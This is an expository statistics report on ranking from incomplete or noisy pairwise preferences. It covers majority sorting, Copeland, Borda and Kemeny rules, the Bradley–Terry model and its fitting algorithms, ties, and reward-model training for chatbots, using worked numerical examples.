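# Bradley–Terry and Mallows models for ranking from incomplete or noisy pairwise preferences

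## Incomplete and noisy preferences, and the rules that order them directly

The Bradley–Terry and Mallows models are statistical models for estimating a ranking from people's preferences. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published theirs in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had described an equivalent model in 1929 for chess tournaments in which some players never met. Colin Mallows published his in 1957. Both models assume that the options have an underlying order and that each person's answers are noisy evidence of it. Chess ratings and the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback are both based on the Bradley–Terry model. Older and simpler rules produce rankings without using probability, by counting answers or treating them as votes. This section is mostly about those rules, because the case for a statistical model depends on where they fail.

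The data are pairwise comparisons, each a single judgement that one of two options is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One AI model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer. Whoever makes such a judgement is called an annotator, and may be a person or another AI model.

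A mark out of ten would carry more information than a comparison, but Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, point to a long line of psychological research in which people assign numbers to many objects inconsistently but judge well which of two is better. For chatbots, Liu, Shi and Sun also stress that most people find it much easier to choose between two replies than to write the ideal one.

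### Missing answers, errors and disagreement

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of options. Four options make six pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a chatbot can give endless different replies to the same question, so the feedback on them covers only a sparse set of the possible comparisons. Comparisons can also be missing for reasons other than cost. Duchi and colleagues mention medical studies, where no one can try every drug on the same patient, and web search, where a user clicks on one or two results and gives no opinion of the rest.

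Preference data are incomplete when some annotators have not compared some pairs. If one annotator skipped a pair that others judged, pooling their answers may fill the gap. Duchi and colleagues describe recording each person's answers in a table with a cell for every ordered pair, then averaging the tables. In the long run, this gives the population's average preference, provided every pair has some chance of being compared. If nobody compared two options, averaging cannot fill the gap. An empty cell is also different from a tie, because ten answers split 5–5 are evidence that annotators consider the two options close, whereas an empty cell provides no evidence about them.

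The answers that do exist can contradict each other because of noise, which is random variation around an order that the model assumes is fixed. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, by Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, describes the simplest version, in which each answer agrees with a single hidden true order with a fixed probability $p$ between 1/2 and 1, independently of all other answers. If $p$ is 0.8, an average of eight out of ten judgements on the same pair will agree with the true order.

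But an 8–2 split can also arise without any mistakes, if eight people really do prefer A, two really do prefer B, and all ten would give the same answers tomorrow. We cannot tell from the tally alone which explanation is true. Asking the same ten people again would help, because random mistakes would not consistently come from the same people. Halpern and colleagues note that standard training methods treat annotators as interchangeable and conflicting answers as noisy observations of one common truth.

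Disagreement can also produce a pattern that no single ranking fits. Suppose one annotator ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This loop is called a majority cycle. Random errors can also create one.

### How annotators compare AI responses for safety

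Much of the later argument relies on comparisons in which annotators judge how harmful AI responses are. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) documents an early case in detail. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic invited crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation went on from there. The main dataset held 42,000 of these comparisons, about four per conversation.

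Several choices in how the data were collected affect what they can mean. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers use their own intuitions about what "harmful" meant. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the data contain no ties. They did not screen workers for agreement. When they checked afterwards, on about 320 examples of both harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons, the company's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

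Other projects give firmer instructions. The guideline in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) defines the more harmless response as the one less likely to cause physical, emotional, psychological or social harm to anyone involved, and lists points to check, such as whether a response suggests peaceful and legal solutions. Sometimes the annotator is an AI model, as in *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), where the model is prompted first to write out the strengths and weaknesses of each response and then to choose the more harmless one using that text.

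A comparison of this kind is one form of safety label, meaning any judgement of how harmful or acceptable an AI output is, such as a category or a rating. Because a comparison is relative, it can leave unclear whether either response is safe. For *Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of chatbots from Meta, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two sampled responses, and for safety also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons, the preferred response was safe and the other was not. Both were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. So in roughly four comparisons out of five, the two responses were either both safe or both unsafe, and the annotator's preference alone does not show which.

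Developers use the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each AI response a score. They usually take an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry formula determines how large the gap should be. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Halpern and colleagues warn that this last step can magnify small errors in the ranking, because when training strongly favours high scores, even a small gap between two responses' scores can shift a large share of the chatbot's output from one to the other.

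### Six ways to rank four options

Combining many comparisons or rankings into one ranking is called rank aggregation. A small example shows how the simple rules do it. It has four options, A, B, C and D, which could be replies to the same dangerous request, and ten comparisons for each pair that annotators looked at. A beats B by 8 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 4, and C beats D by 7 to 3. Nobody compared A with C, A with D or B with D.

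The comparison graph has a point for each option and a link between any two options that annotators have compared. Here it is the chain A–B–C–D.

**Majority sorting** turns each link into an arrow from the option that most answers favoured to the other one, then lines up the options so that every arrow points forwards. Computer scientists call this procedure topological sorting. It finds an option that no arrow points to, adds it to the ranking, erases it along with its arrows, and repeats. At the start, only A has no arrow pointing to it. Removing A frees B, then C, then D, so the ranking is A, B, C, D. The method places A above D by following the chain, although no annotator compared them. If nobody had compared B with C either, the chain would have split into two pieces, and six rankings would have fit the arrows equally well.

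A cruder rule orders options by **win count**, the number of individual comparisons each has won. The counts are 8 for A, 8 for B (2 against A and 6 against C), 11 for C (4 against B and 7 against D) and 3 for D. C comes first, even though A beat B and B beat C, because C took part in twenty comparisons and A in only ten. A could not have reached 11 even by winning every one. Procaccia and colleagues also use a score that adds up wins, but they give every pair the same number of comparisons, so no option gains an advantage from being compared more often.

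The **win rate** corrects for how often an option appeared by dividing its wins by its comparisons. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) assigns 0.5 to an option with no comparisons. The win rates are 0.80 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.30 for D, so A ranks first again. C still ranks above B, despite losing to B by 6 to 4, because half of B's comparisons were against A, a strong opponent, and half of C's were against D, a weak one. The win rate does not adjust for the strength of an option's opponents.

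The **Copeland rule** ranks options by how many others each one beats by majority, whatever the margin. A, B and C each beat one other option and D beats none, so the first three tie. Some versions subtract defeats. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), for example, ranks by net wins, which would put A alone at the top, with B and C tied behind it. AI developers use the rule more often than they name it. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair and discard the margin before fitting a reward model, and they show that under ideal conditions this is equivalent to ranking by Copeland.

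The **Borda score** of an option is its average probability of being preferred to another option from the set. In elections where voters rank every candidate, this is equivalent to giving a candidate one point for each rival that a voter places lower. The score is easy to compute from complete data, but it can't be computed in the example. A's score is the average of three probabilities, and the data give only one of them (0.8 against B). Depending on what annotators would have answered about C and D, A's score could be anything from 0.27 to 0.93, and D's anything from 0.10 to 0.77. The missing answers could reverse the order of any two of the four options. Averaging over only the pairs that annotators did compare gives the win rate again, which still depends on which opponents each option faced. If every pair had received the same number of comparisons, the win count, the win rate and the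 Borda score would all produce the same order, so they differ here only because data are missing.

A **Kemeny ranking** is a ranking that contradicts the fewest observed comparisons. One way to find it is to list every possible order and count the comparisons each one contradicts. The order A, B, C, D contradicts the 2 answers that favoured B over A, the 4 that favoured C over B and the 3 that favoured D over C, for a total of 9. This is the lowest total, and five orders tie for second with 11 each. The rule still works when some pairs are missing, because they add nothing to the count, and *LLMs Judge Themselves* makes the same point about rankings that leave some options out. The drawback is computing time, since four options have 24 possible orders but ten have more than 3.6 million. Procaccia and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to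 find the answer and stays fast as the number of options grows.

Papers on AI feedback do not use the names of these rules uniformly. For instance, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) calls an item's total wins its "Borda count" and uses Copeland's name for a schedule in which every item is compared with every other. In this report's terms, both would be win counts.

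These rules can also disagree when the data are complete. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (2026) gives an example with complete rankings of five candidates in which Copeland gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, Borda swaps the third and fourth, and Kemeny swaps the first two. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, imagine three athletes in five events. Athlete C finishes ahead of each rival in most events, so Copeland and Kemeny must both put C first. Borda ties A and C because it also takes account of how low an athlete places in the events they don't win. Which result is right depends on what the ranking is meant to reward.

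### When the majorities run in a circle

Suppose annotators then compare A and D ten times, and D wins 6 to 4. Every option now has an arrow pointing at it (from A to B, from B to C, from C to D and from D back to A), so the extra data leaves majority sorting with no place to start. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) defines a set of votes as conflicting when the arrows contain a loop.

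| Rule | Three pairs compared | After D beats A by 6 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority sorting | A, B, C, D | no ranking |
| Win count | C, then A and B tied, then D | A, C, D, B |
| Win rate | A, C, B, D | A, C, D, B |
| Copeland rule | A, B and C tied, then D | all four tied |
| Borda score | undetermined | undetermined |
| Kemeny ranking | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D tied with C, D, A, B |

In the win count column, A rises from a tie for second place to first after losing 4–6 to D, because the defeat still adds four wins. Win rate is a more sensible measure here, since A's falls from 0.80 to 0.60.

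Kemeny still gives a best ranking despite the cycle, but no longer a unique one. The order A, B, C, D now contradicts 15 comparisons, the earlier 9 plus the 6 that favoured D over A. The order C, D, A, B also contradicts 15, because it accepts D's 6 to 4 win over A but overrides B's 6 to 4 win over C. Both rankings put A above B and C above D, but they disagree on the other four pairs, so they don't settle whether A is better than C.

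A common response is to break the loop by deleting arrows. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) tries to delete as few as possible and reads the ranking off what remains. In the example, deleting any one of the four arrows breaks the loop, and each choice gives a different ranking. The method treats an 8–2 result the same as a 6–4 one, so it allows the ranking B, C, D, A, which contradicts 19 comparisons. Kemeny also counts the answers behind each arrow, which narrows the four rankings to two.

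Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had AI models judge every pair among four responses to the same prompt. The share of cases with loops ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They treat the loops as random measurement error and delete arrows until no loops remain. That reading is plausible for a single AI judge assessing a single quality, though they derive it from their own model of noise and did not observe it directly. It fits a panel of people poorly, because the three consistent annotators described earlier produced a loop without anyone making a mistake, and deleting an arrow there would override a real majority.

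### What the counts leave out

Before the extra ten comparisons, majority sorting and Kemeny both put A above D. Neither rule estimates how often annotators would prefer A to D. It could be 95% of the time or 55%, and the difference matters a lot for a reward model, which has to score responses that no annotator has seen. D turned out to win, but a rule that outputs only an order can't show how surprising that result was.

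The rules also don't distinguish well-supported results from weakly supported ones. Majority sorting and Copeland treat 6–4 the same as 600–400. If annotators had no preference between B and C and answered by tossing a coin, ten answers would still split 6–4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time. The clearest result in the example is 8–2 for A over B, but coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 11% of the time. Win counts and Kemeny use the size of the margins, but they too return only an order, with no indication of how easily another ten answers might overturn it.

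Both gaps exist because the rules don't account for why answers conflict. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring A to D. D would still win at least six comparisons out of ten about one time in six, and the loop in the example would be an accident that more data would probably remove. But if the annotators are split into camps, as in the three-person cycle, more data would only confirm the loop. The counting and voting rules treat these cases identically, though experiments may show that they still outperform a statistical model. Estimating the probability of the next answer requires an assumption about why people disagree. The Bradley–Terry model makes a very simple one, that each option has a single score and the difference between two scores determines the odds of preferring one option to the other.

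## How the Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives every option $i$ a score $s_i$, which can be any number, positive or negative. The probability that option $i$ beats option $j$ in a single comparison is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

In the second form, the probability of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Options with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to the others. A common convention is to make the scores average zero.

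The arithmetic is often easier with $\pi_i=e^{s_i}$, which is called the option's strength. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ becomes $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, and the odds are $\pi_i/\pi_j$. If A has strength 4 and B has strength 1, the odds that A wins are 4 to 1, so A wins 80% of the time. Newman (2022) notes in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* that when the scores average zero, an option's strength equals its odds of beating an option of average score.

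### Where the formula comes from

Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, asserted the formula without deriving it, as the statistician Mark Glickman notes in *Introductory note to 1928*. Bradley and Terry did not cite Zermelo's paper, so they may not have known of it. The World Chess Federation's Elo ratings use the formula on a scale where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

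Psychology offered a reason for a formula of this kind. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person who looks at an option experiences a value that varies from one occasion to the next. In modern notation this hidden utility is $u_i=s_i+\varepsilon_i$, the option's score plus a random error, and the person picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. Thurstone assumed that the errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The difference between two normal errors is also normal, so his model gives

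$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\Phi(s_i-s_j),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the unit of the scores is chosen to make the standard deviation of the difference equal to 1.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from the same account with a different error distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. The quickest way to see this is to imagine a race. Give each option a random finishing time $Z_i$ from an exponential distribution with rate $\pi_i$, so that stronger options tend to finish sooner, and let the first to finish win. Option $i$ wins at time $t$ if it finishes then and $j$ is still running. Adding up over all possible times gives

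$$P(Z_i<Z_j)=\int_0^\infty \pi_i e^{-\pi_i t}\,e^{-\pi_j t}\,dt=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

Csiszár (2012), in *EM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, uses this race to model rankings of any length, the simplest being a ranking of two options. Setting $u_i=-\log Z_i$ turns the times back into utilities, with the shortest time giving the highest utility. Since $Z_i$ is a standard exponential variable $E_i$ divided by $\pi_i$, the utility is $u_i=s_i-\log E_i$, where $-\log E_i$ is a Gumbel error with the same distribution for every option.

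Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, report that the two error distributions produce very similar fitted models in practice. The models differ mainly when the gap between two options is large.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the formula in 1959 by a route that makes no mention of errors. His choice axiom concerns what happens when someone chooses from a smaller set $S$ instead of a larger set $T$:

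$$p_S(i)=\frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k\in S}p_T(k)}.$$

Suppose annotators choose the best of three replies and pick them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Under Luce's choice axiom, removing the third reply leaves the odds between the first two at 5 to 3, so annotators would pick them 62.5% and 37.5% of the time. In general, let $p_T(i)$ be the probability of choosing $i$ from the full set $T$, and set $\pi_i=p_T(i)$. If the subset $S$ contains only $i$ and $j$, the axiom gives the Bradley–Terry formula, in which $i$ is chosen with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$.

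As Hamilton and colleagues explain, Luce expected the axiom to hold for simple decisions but doubted it for complex ones that people make in stages. An annotator might first decide whether a chatbot should refuse a request, and only then look at the wording. Given one helpful reply and two nearly identical refusals, this annotator might pick the helpful reply half the time and each refusal a quarter of the time. Removing one refusal should leave the helpful reply at a half, but the axiom predicts two thirds. The objection matters less for pairwise data, because this annotator would split every pair evenly and three equal scores would fit those answers perfectly.

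### From answers to scores

Fitting the model means working backwards from the answers to the scores. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times that $i$ beat $j$. If the answers are independent of each other, the probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. This product, seen as a function of the scores, is the likelihood:

$$L(s)=\prod_{i,j}\left(\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}\right)^{w_{ij}}.$$

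The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores that maximizes $L$. Zermelo used this method when statisticians were only beginning to develop its theory.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the maximum in the same place. Now raise $s_i$ slightly. Write $p_{ij}$ for the model's probability that $i$ beats $j$. Each win of $i$ over $j$ adds to the log-likelihood at the rate $1-p_{ij}$, and each loss subtracts from it at the rate $p_{ij}$. At the maximum these effects cancel:

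$$\sum_j\big[w_{ij}(1-p_{ij})-w_{ji}\,p_{ij}\big]=0,
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
\sum_j w_{ij}=\sum_j (w_{ij}+w_{ji})\,p_{ij}.$$

The left side of the last equation is the number of comparisons that option $i$ won. The right side is its expected number of wins under the model, given which opponents it faced and how often. So the best-fitting scores are those that make every option's expected wins equal its observed wins.

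The chain A–B–C–D, where A beat B by 8 to 2, B beat C by 6 to 4 and C beat D by 7 to 3, is simple enough to solve by hand. All ten of A's comparisons were against B and it won eight, so $p_{AB}$ must be 0.8. B also won eight comparisons. The model expects it to win two against A, which leaves six out of ten against C. The same reasoning gives C a 70% chance against D. The odds along the chain are therefore 4, 1.5 and 7/3, and because each is a ratio of two strengths, they multiply:

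$$\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_D}=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}\times\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_C}\times\frac{\pi_C}{\pi_D}=4\times1.5\times\frac{7}{3}=14.$$

The scores are 1.45 for A, 0.07 for B, −0.34 for C and −1.18 for D. B ranks above C, even though C has the higher win rate. The model predicts that A would beat D at odds of 14 to 1, or 93% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

Some statisticians have argued that multiplying the odds is right in itself. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1983 argument by Thomas Jech for comparing two options, A and C, through a third, B. A is compared once with B, and B once with C. A wins if A beats B and B beats C, C wins if both results go the other way, and otherwise there is no verdict. With the chain's probabilities, A wins 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time and C wins 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. The ratio is 6, the product of the odds 4 and 1.5. Jech called this the only correct method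 for incomplete tournaments, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues consider "a little bold".

Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model both fit the three observed pairs exactly, so the thirty answers on the chain cannot show which model better predicts A against D. Thurstone's model adds gaps on the normal scale and predicts 95%, or about 18 to 1. The Bradley–Terry prediction of 93% therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the errors.

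### Fitting the loop step by step

When annotators did compare A with D, D won 6 to 4. If A really had a 93% chance of winning each comparison, the chance of D winning six or more out of ten would be only about 1 in 70,000. The 93% is an uncertain estimate from few answers, so the result is less surprising than that, but it still clearly fits badly with the old scores.

The comparison graph is now a loop, and solving for one option at a time no longer works because each strength depends on two others. Zermelo's solution was to rearrange the condition on expected wins so that $\pi_i$ stands alone on the left, then apply it repeatedly:

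$$\pi_i\leftarrow\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij}+w_{ji})/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}.$$

Every strength starts at 1. A has 12 wins, so its new strength is 12/(10/2 + 10/2) = 1.2. B has 8 wins, and its update uses A's new strength, giving 8/(10/2.2 + 10/2) = 0.84. C then moves to 1.05 and D to 0.96. After each pass, the strengths are rescaled so that their product is 1, which keeps the average score at zero. Four passes bring every strength within 0.01 of its final value, which is 1.29 for A, 0.78 for B, 1.05 for C and 0.95 for D.

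The procedure never makes the fit worse. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why with a general technique. Each step replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that touches it at the current strengths and lies below it elsewhere, then maximizes the simpler function. The log-likelihood at that maximum is at least as high as before. For the basic Bradley–Terry model, this technique produces exactly Zermelo's algorithm.

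Zermelo's algorithm can be slow, and Newman found a faster one by grouping the terms of the same condition differently:

$$\pi_i\leftarrow\pi_i\times\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,p_{ij}}.$$

The current strengths give the probabilities, and less likely wins and losses count for more. On the four-option loop, this version comes within 0.01 of the answer in two passes. Newman tested both versions on simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, where Zermelo's needed 1,270 passes on average and his own needed 12. The gain was smaller on real data, at 41-fold for a survey in which people judged which of two photographed faces looked older, and about threefold for American football.

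Part of the speed comes from updating the strengths one at a time, as Han, Lu and Xu (2026) show in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*. Newman's version may never converge if it updates every strength at once. For example, suppose one option has beaten another in 8 of 10 comparisons, and both start with equal strengths. Simultaneous updates move the odds to 16 to 1, then back to 1 to 1, and keep alternating. Updating one option and then the other gives the correct odds of 4 to 1 after a single pass.

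The table compares the observed results with the probabilities from both fits.

| Pair | Observed share | Fitted to three pairs | Fitted to four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| C over B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| C over D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| A over D | 0.40 (added later) | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A over C | none | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| B over D | none | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The new scores are 0.25 for A, 0.05 for C, −0.05 for D and −0.25 for B. B has dropped from second place to last, although none of the new comparisons involved B. D's wins over A raise D's score, and C's score rises too because C beat D. The same wins lower A's score, which in turn lowers B's score because B lost to A by 8 to 2. C now ranks above B even though B won their direct comparisons by 6 to 4.

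### Why the model cannot represent a cycle

No set of scores can reproduce all four majorities, because they form a cycle. In the model, A beats B more than half the time only if A has the higher score. If B also scored higher than C, C higher than D, and D higher than A, then A's score would have to be higher than itself. The model's odds around any cycle must multiply to 1, because each strength appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. The observed odds around this cycle multiply to 4 × 1.5 × 7/3 × 1.5 = 21.

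More data would not help if the cycle were real. The condition on expected wins uses only each option's total wins and the number of times each pair met, so changes that preserve these numbers do not affect the fitted scores. For example, if one win on each of the four links moves from the majority to the other side, the results become 7–3 for A over B, 5–5 for B and C, 6–4 for C over D, and 5–5 for D and A. This second data set has no majority cycle, but every option has the same number of wins as before, so the fitted scores are identical and cannot be used to tell which data set produced them.

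In the example, the fit lowers each of the four probabilities around the loop by the same amount, about 0.175. The probability of preferring A over B falls from 0.80 to roughly 0.62, B over C from 0.60 to 0.42, C over D from 0.70 to 0.52, and D over A from 0.60 to 0.42. This is a reasonable correction if the cycle was an accident of ten noisy answers per pair, but if it reflects what annotators really prefer, the model has removed a true feature of the data.

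This kind of restriction is called stochastic transitivity, meaning consistency between probabilistic preferences. The weak form rules out majority cycles by requiring that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The strong form also requires A's probability of beating C to be at least the larger of the other two probabilities. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model both satisfy the strong form because the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C.

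Data can therefore disagree with the model even when a single ranking fits every majority. Suppose A beats B by 8 to 2 and B beats C by 8 to 2, but A beats C by only 6 to 4. Under the model, the first two results imply that A should beat C at odds of 16 to 1. The best fit gets the order right, but it gives A 64% against B, B 64% against C, and A 76% against C, while the observed rates are 80%, 80%, and 60%. This could happen if annotators noticed one difference between A and B and another between B and C, then had trouble weighing the two differences against each other when they compared A with C.

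### Adding ties

The basic formula does not allow for ties, such as when an annotator considers two responses equally good. The simplest remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each option, as the Elo system does. Zermelo suggested a similar method in a footnote, counting every win and loss twice and each draw as one win and one loss. The estimated strengths are sensible, but Glickman warns that doubling the data makes them look more certain than they are.

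Two extensions give ties a probability of their own. In the version by Rao and Kupper, which Csiszár describes, an option wins only if its momentary utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold, $\log\theta$. Smaller differences produce a tie. The probability that $i$ wins is $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\theta\pi_j)$, with $\theta$ greater than 1. Davidson's version, which Newman fits with a faster algorithm, instead adds a term for ties, $\tau=2\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$, to the denominator:

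$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\tau},\qquad
P(\text{tie})=\frac{\tau}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\tau}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the odds of a tie between two equally strong options. In both versions ties become rarer as the gap grows.

The difference matters when researchers discard close calls, as Anthropic's team did with the weakest preferences in its harmlessness data. Under Davidson's model, removing ties leaves the odds between winning and losing at exactly $\pi_i/\pi_j$, so the scores stay correct on average. Under Rao and Kupper's, removing them exaggerates the gaps between scores. For example, suppose annotators would prefer one option to another at 14 to 1 if they had to choose, and $\theta$ is 2, so that equal options tie a third of the time. The stronger option then wins 87.5% of comparisons and loses 3.4%, so its odds appear to be about 25 to 1 once the ties are removed. Researchers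 cannot tell which model applies from the remaining data alone.

### When a neural network supplies the scores

A reward model uses the same likelihood. The options are now responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a network calculates the score $r(x,y)$ from the text. For $n$ comparisons, with $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_k,y_{w,k})-r(x_k,y_{l,k})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

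The function $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the difference between two scores, so each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, but training adjusts the network's parameters rather than a separate score for each response.

The size of each adjustment depends on how wrong the model was. The adjustment widens the gap between the two scores, and its size equals the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator did not prefer. If the scores are equal, this is 0.5, and the loss for that comparison is 0.69. The adjustment falls to 0.05 if the preferred response is already 3 points ahead and rises to 0.95 if it is 3 points behind. A labeling mistake on an easy pair therefore affects the network more than a correct label on a difficult one.

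Sharing parameters across responses lets a reward model score a response that no annotator has seen. In their survey of training from human feedback, Liu and colleagues explain this with a simple case in which the network turns each response into a list of features and the score is their weighted sum. Fitting the weights is then logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on the differences between the two responses' features. The rule about expected and observed wins now applies to features instead of individual responses. If one feature records whether a response is a refusal, the fitted model's expected number of wins for refusals against non-refusals equals the number in the data. These totals can match even when the model's predictions are wrong for refusals to a particular kind of request.

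Liu and colleagues also stress that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another, and no particular score marks the point at which a response becomes safe.

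## What missing comparisons do to Bradley–Terry scores

The Bradley–Terry model can predict the result of a comparison that nobody made, provided that other comparisons connect the two options. On the chain A–B–C–D, the model used thirty answers, none comparing A with D directly, to estimate a 93% chance that A would beat D. When the two were then compared, D won 6 to 4. The percentage alone does not show how wrong the prediction could be.

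### Inferring a pair through other pairs

Missing pairs would do no harm if the observed shares matched the true probabilities exactly. Gyarmati, Orbán-Mihálykó and colleagues (2022), in *The incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process and Bradley-Terry model*, proved that the maximum likelihood estimate would then recover every score from any connected comparison graph, meaning one with a path of comparisons between every two options. Real shares are noisy, so different paths between the same two options usually imply different odds. After annotators compared A with D, two paths led from A to C. The path through B makes A the favourite at 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, while the path through D makes C the favourite at 1.5 × 7/3 = 3.5 to 1. The fitted model's estimate falls between the two, giving A a 55% chance of beating C.

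These inferences depend heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose X and Y each beat a third option, H, 80% of the time, and nobody has compared X with Y. The model gives X and Y equal scores and predicts an even split. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues study weaker assumptions, such as strong stochastic transitivity alone, in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017). Under that assumption, annotators could prefer X to Y anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, and more comparisons with H would not narrow the range. They prove that many connected graphs have this problem, but that assigning options to positions in the graph at random makes accurate estimates possible on average. A connected graph with enough answers on each link is sufficient for the Bradley–Terry model only because the model assumes that score gaps add up.

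### When a score runs to infinity

A connected graph does not guarantee finite scores. Suppose A had beaten B by 10 to 0 instead of 8 to 2. With a score gap of 3, the model gives those ten answers a combined probability of 62%. A gap of 5 raises it to 94%, and a gap of 10 to 99.95%. The likelihood keeps rising as A's score grows, so no finite score maximizes it.

The mathematician Lester Ford published the exact condition for avoiding this in 1957. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, also credit Zermelo with the result and give an equivalent condition, that a sequence of wins leads from every option to every other. If the condition holds, the maximum likelihood scores are finite and unique once we fix their average.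 The original chain meets the condition because both options in every linked pair won at least twice. The 10–0 result doesn't, because nothing has beaten A. The condition can also fail because of a whole group, for instance if every refusal in a data set beat every non-refusal that annotators compared it with.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show what the data still determine when the condition fails. If chains of wins connect two options in both directions, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run in only one direction, the option at the start of the chain gets a probability of exactly 1. After the 10–0 result, the model therefore gives A a 100% chance against C and D, even though A was never compared with either. If no chain connects the two options in either direction,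 any probability fits equally well. This would be the case for A and C if each had beaten B 10–0 and they had never been compared with each other.

Ford's condition often fails when there are few comparisons. If the chain's fitted probabilities were exactly right and annotators repeated all thirty comparisons, at least one link would come out 10–0 about 14% of the time. With a single comparison per link, a chain always fails. *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of 100 equally strong options with about ten comparisons each, in which the condition failed in 70% of trials. With 500 options and about 23 comparisons each, it failed in 1%. When the strongest of the 500 options was 500 times as strong as the weakest, the condition almost always failed with 23 comparisons each, and it still failed in 6% of trials with 56.

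One fix is to drop the options that cause the problem, as Han and colleagues did when they removed players who never won or never lost from a season of men's professional tennis. This would be a strange choice for ranking AI responses, since an unbeaten response may well be the best one.

### A prior keeps the scores finite

The usual repair is a prior, which is an assumption about the scores made before seeing any answers. If the assumption is that scores scatter around zero in a bell-shaped curve, the fit maximises

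$$\log L(s)-\lambda\sum_i s_i^2$$

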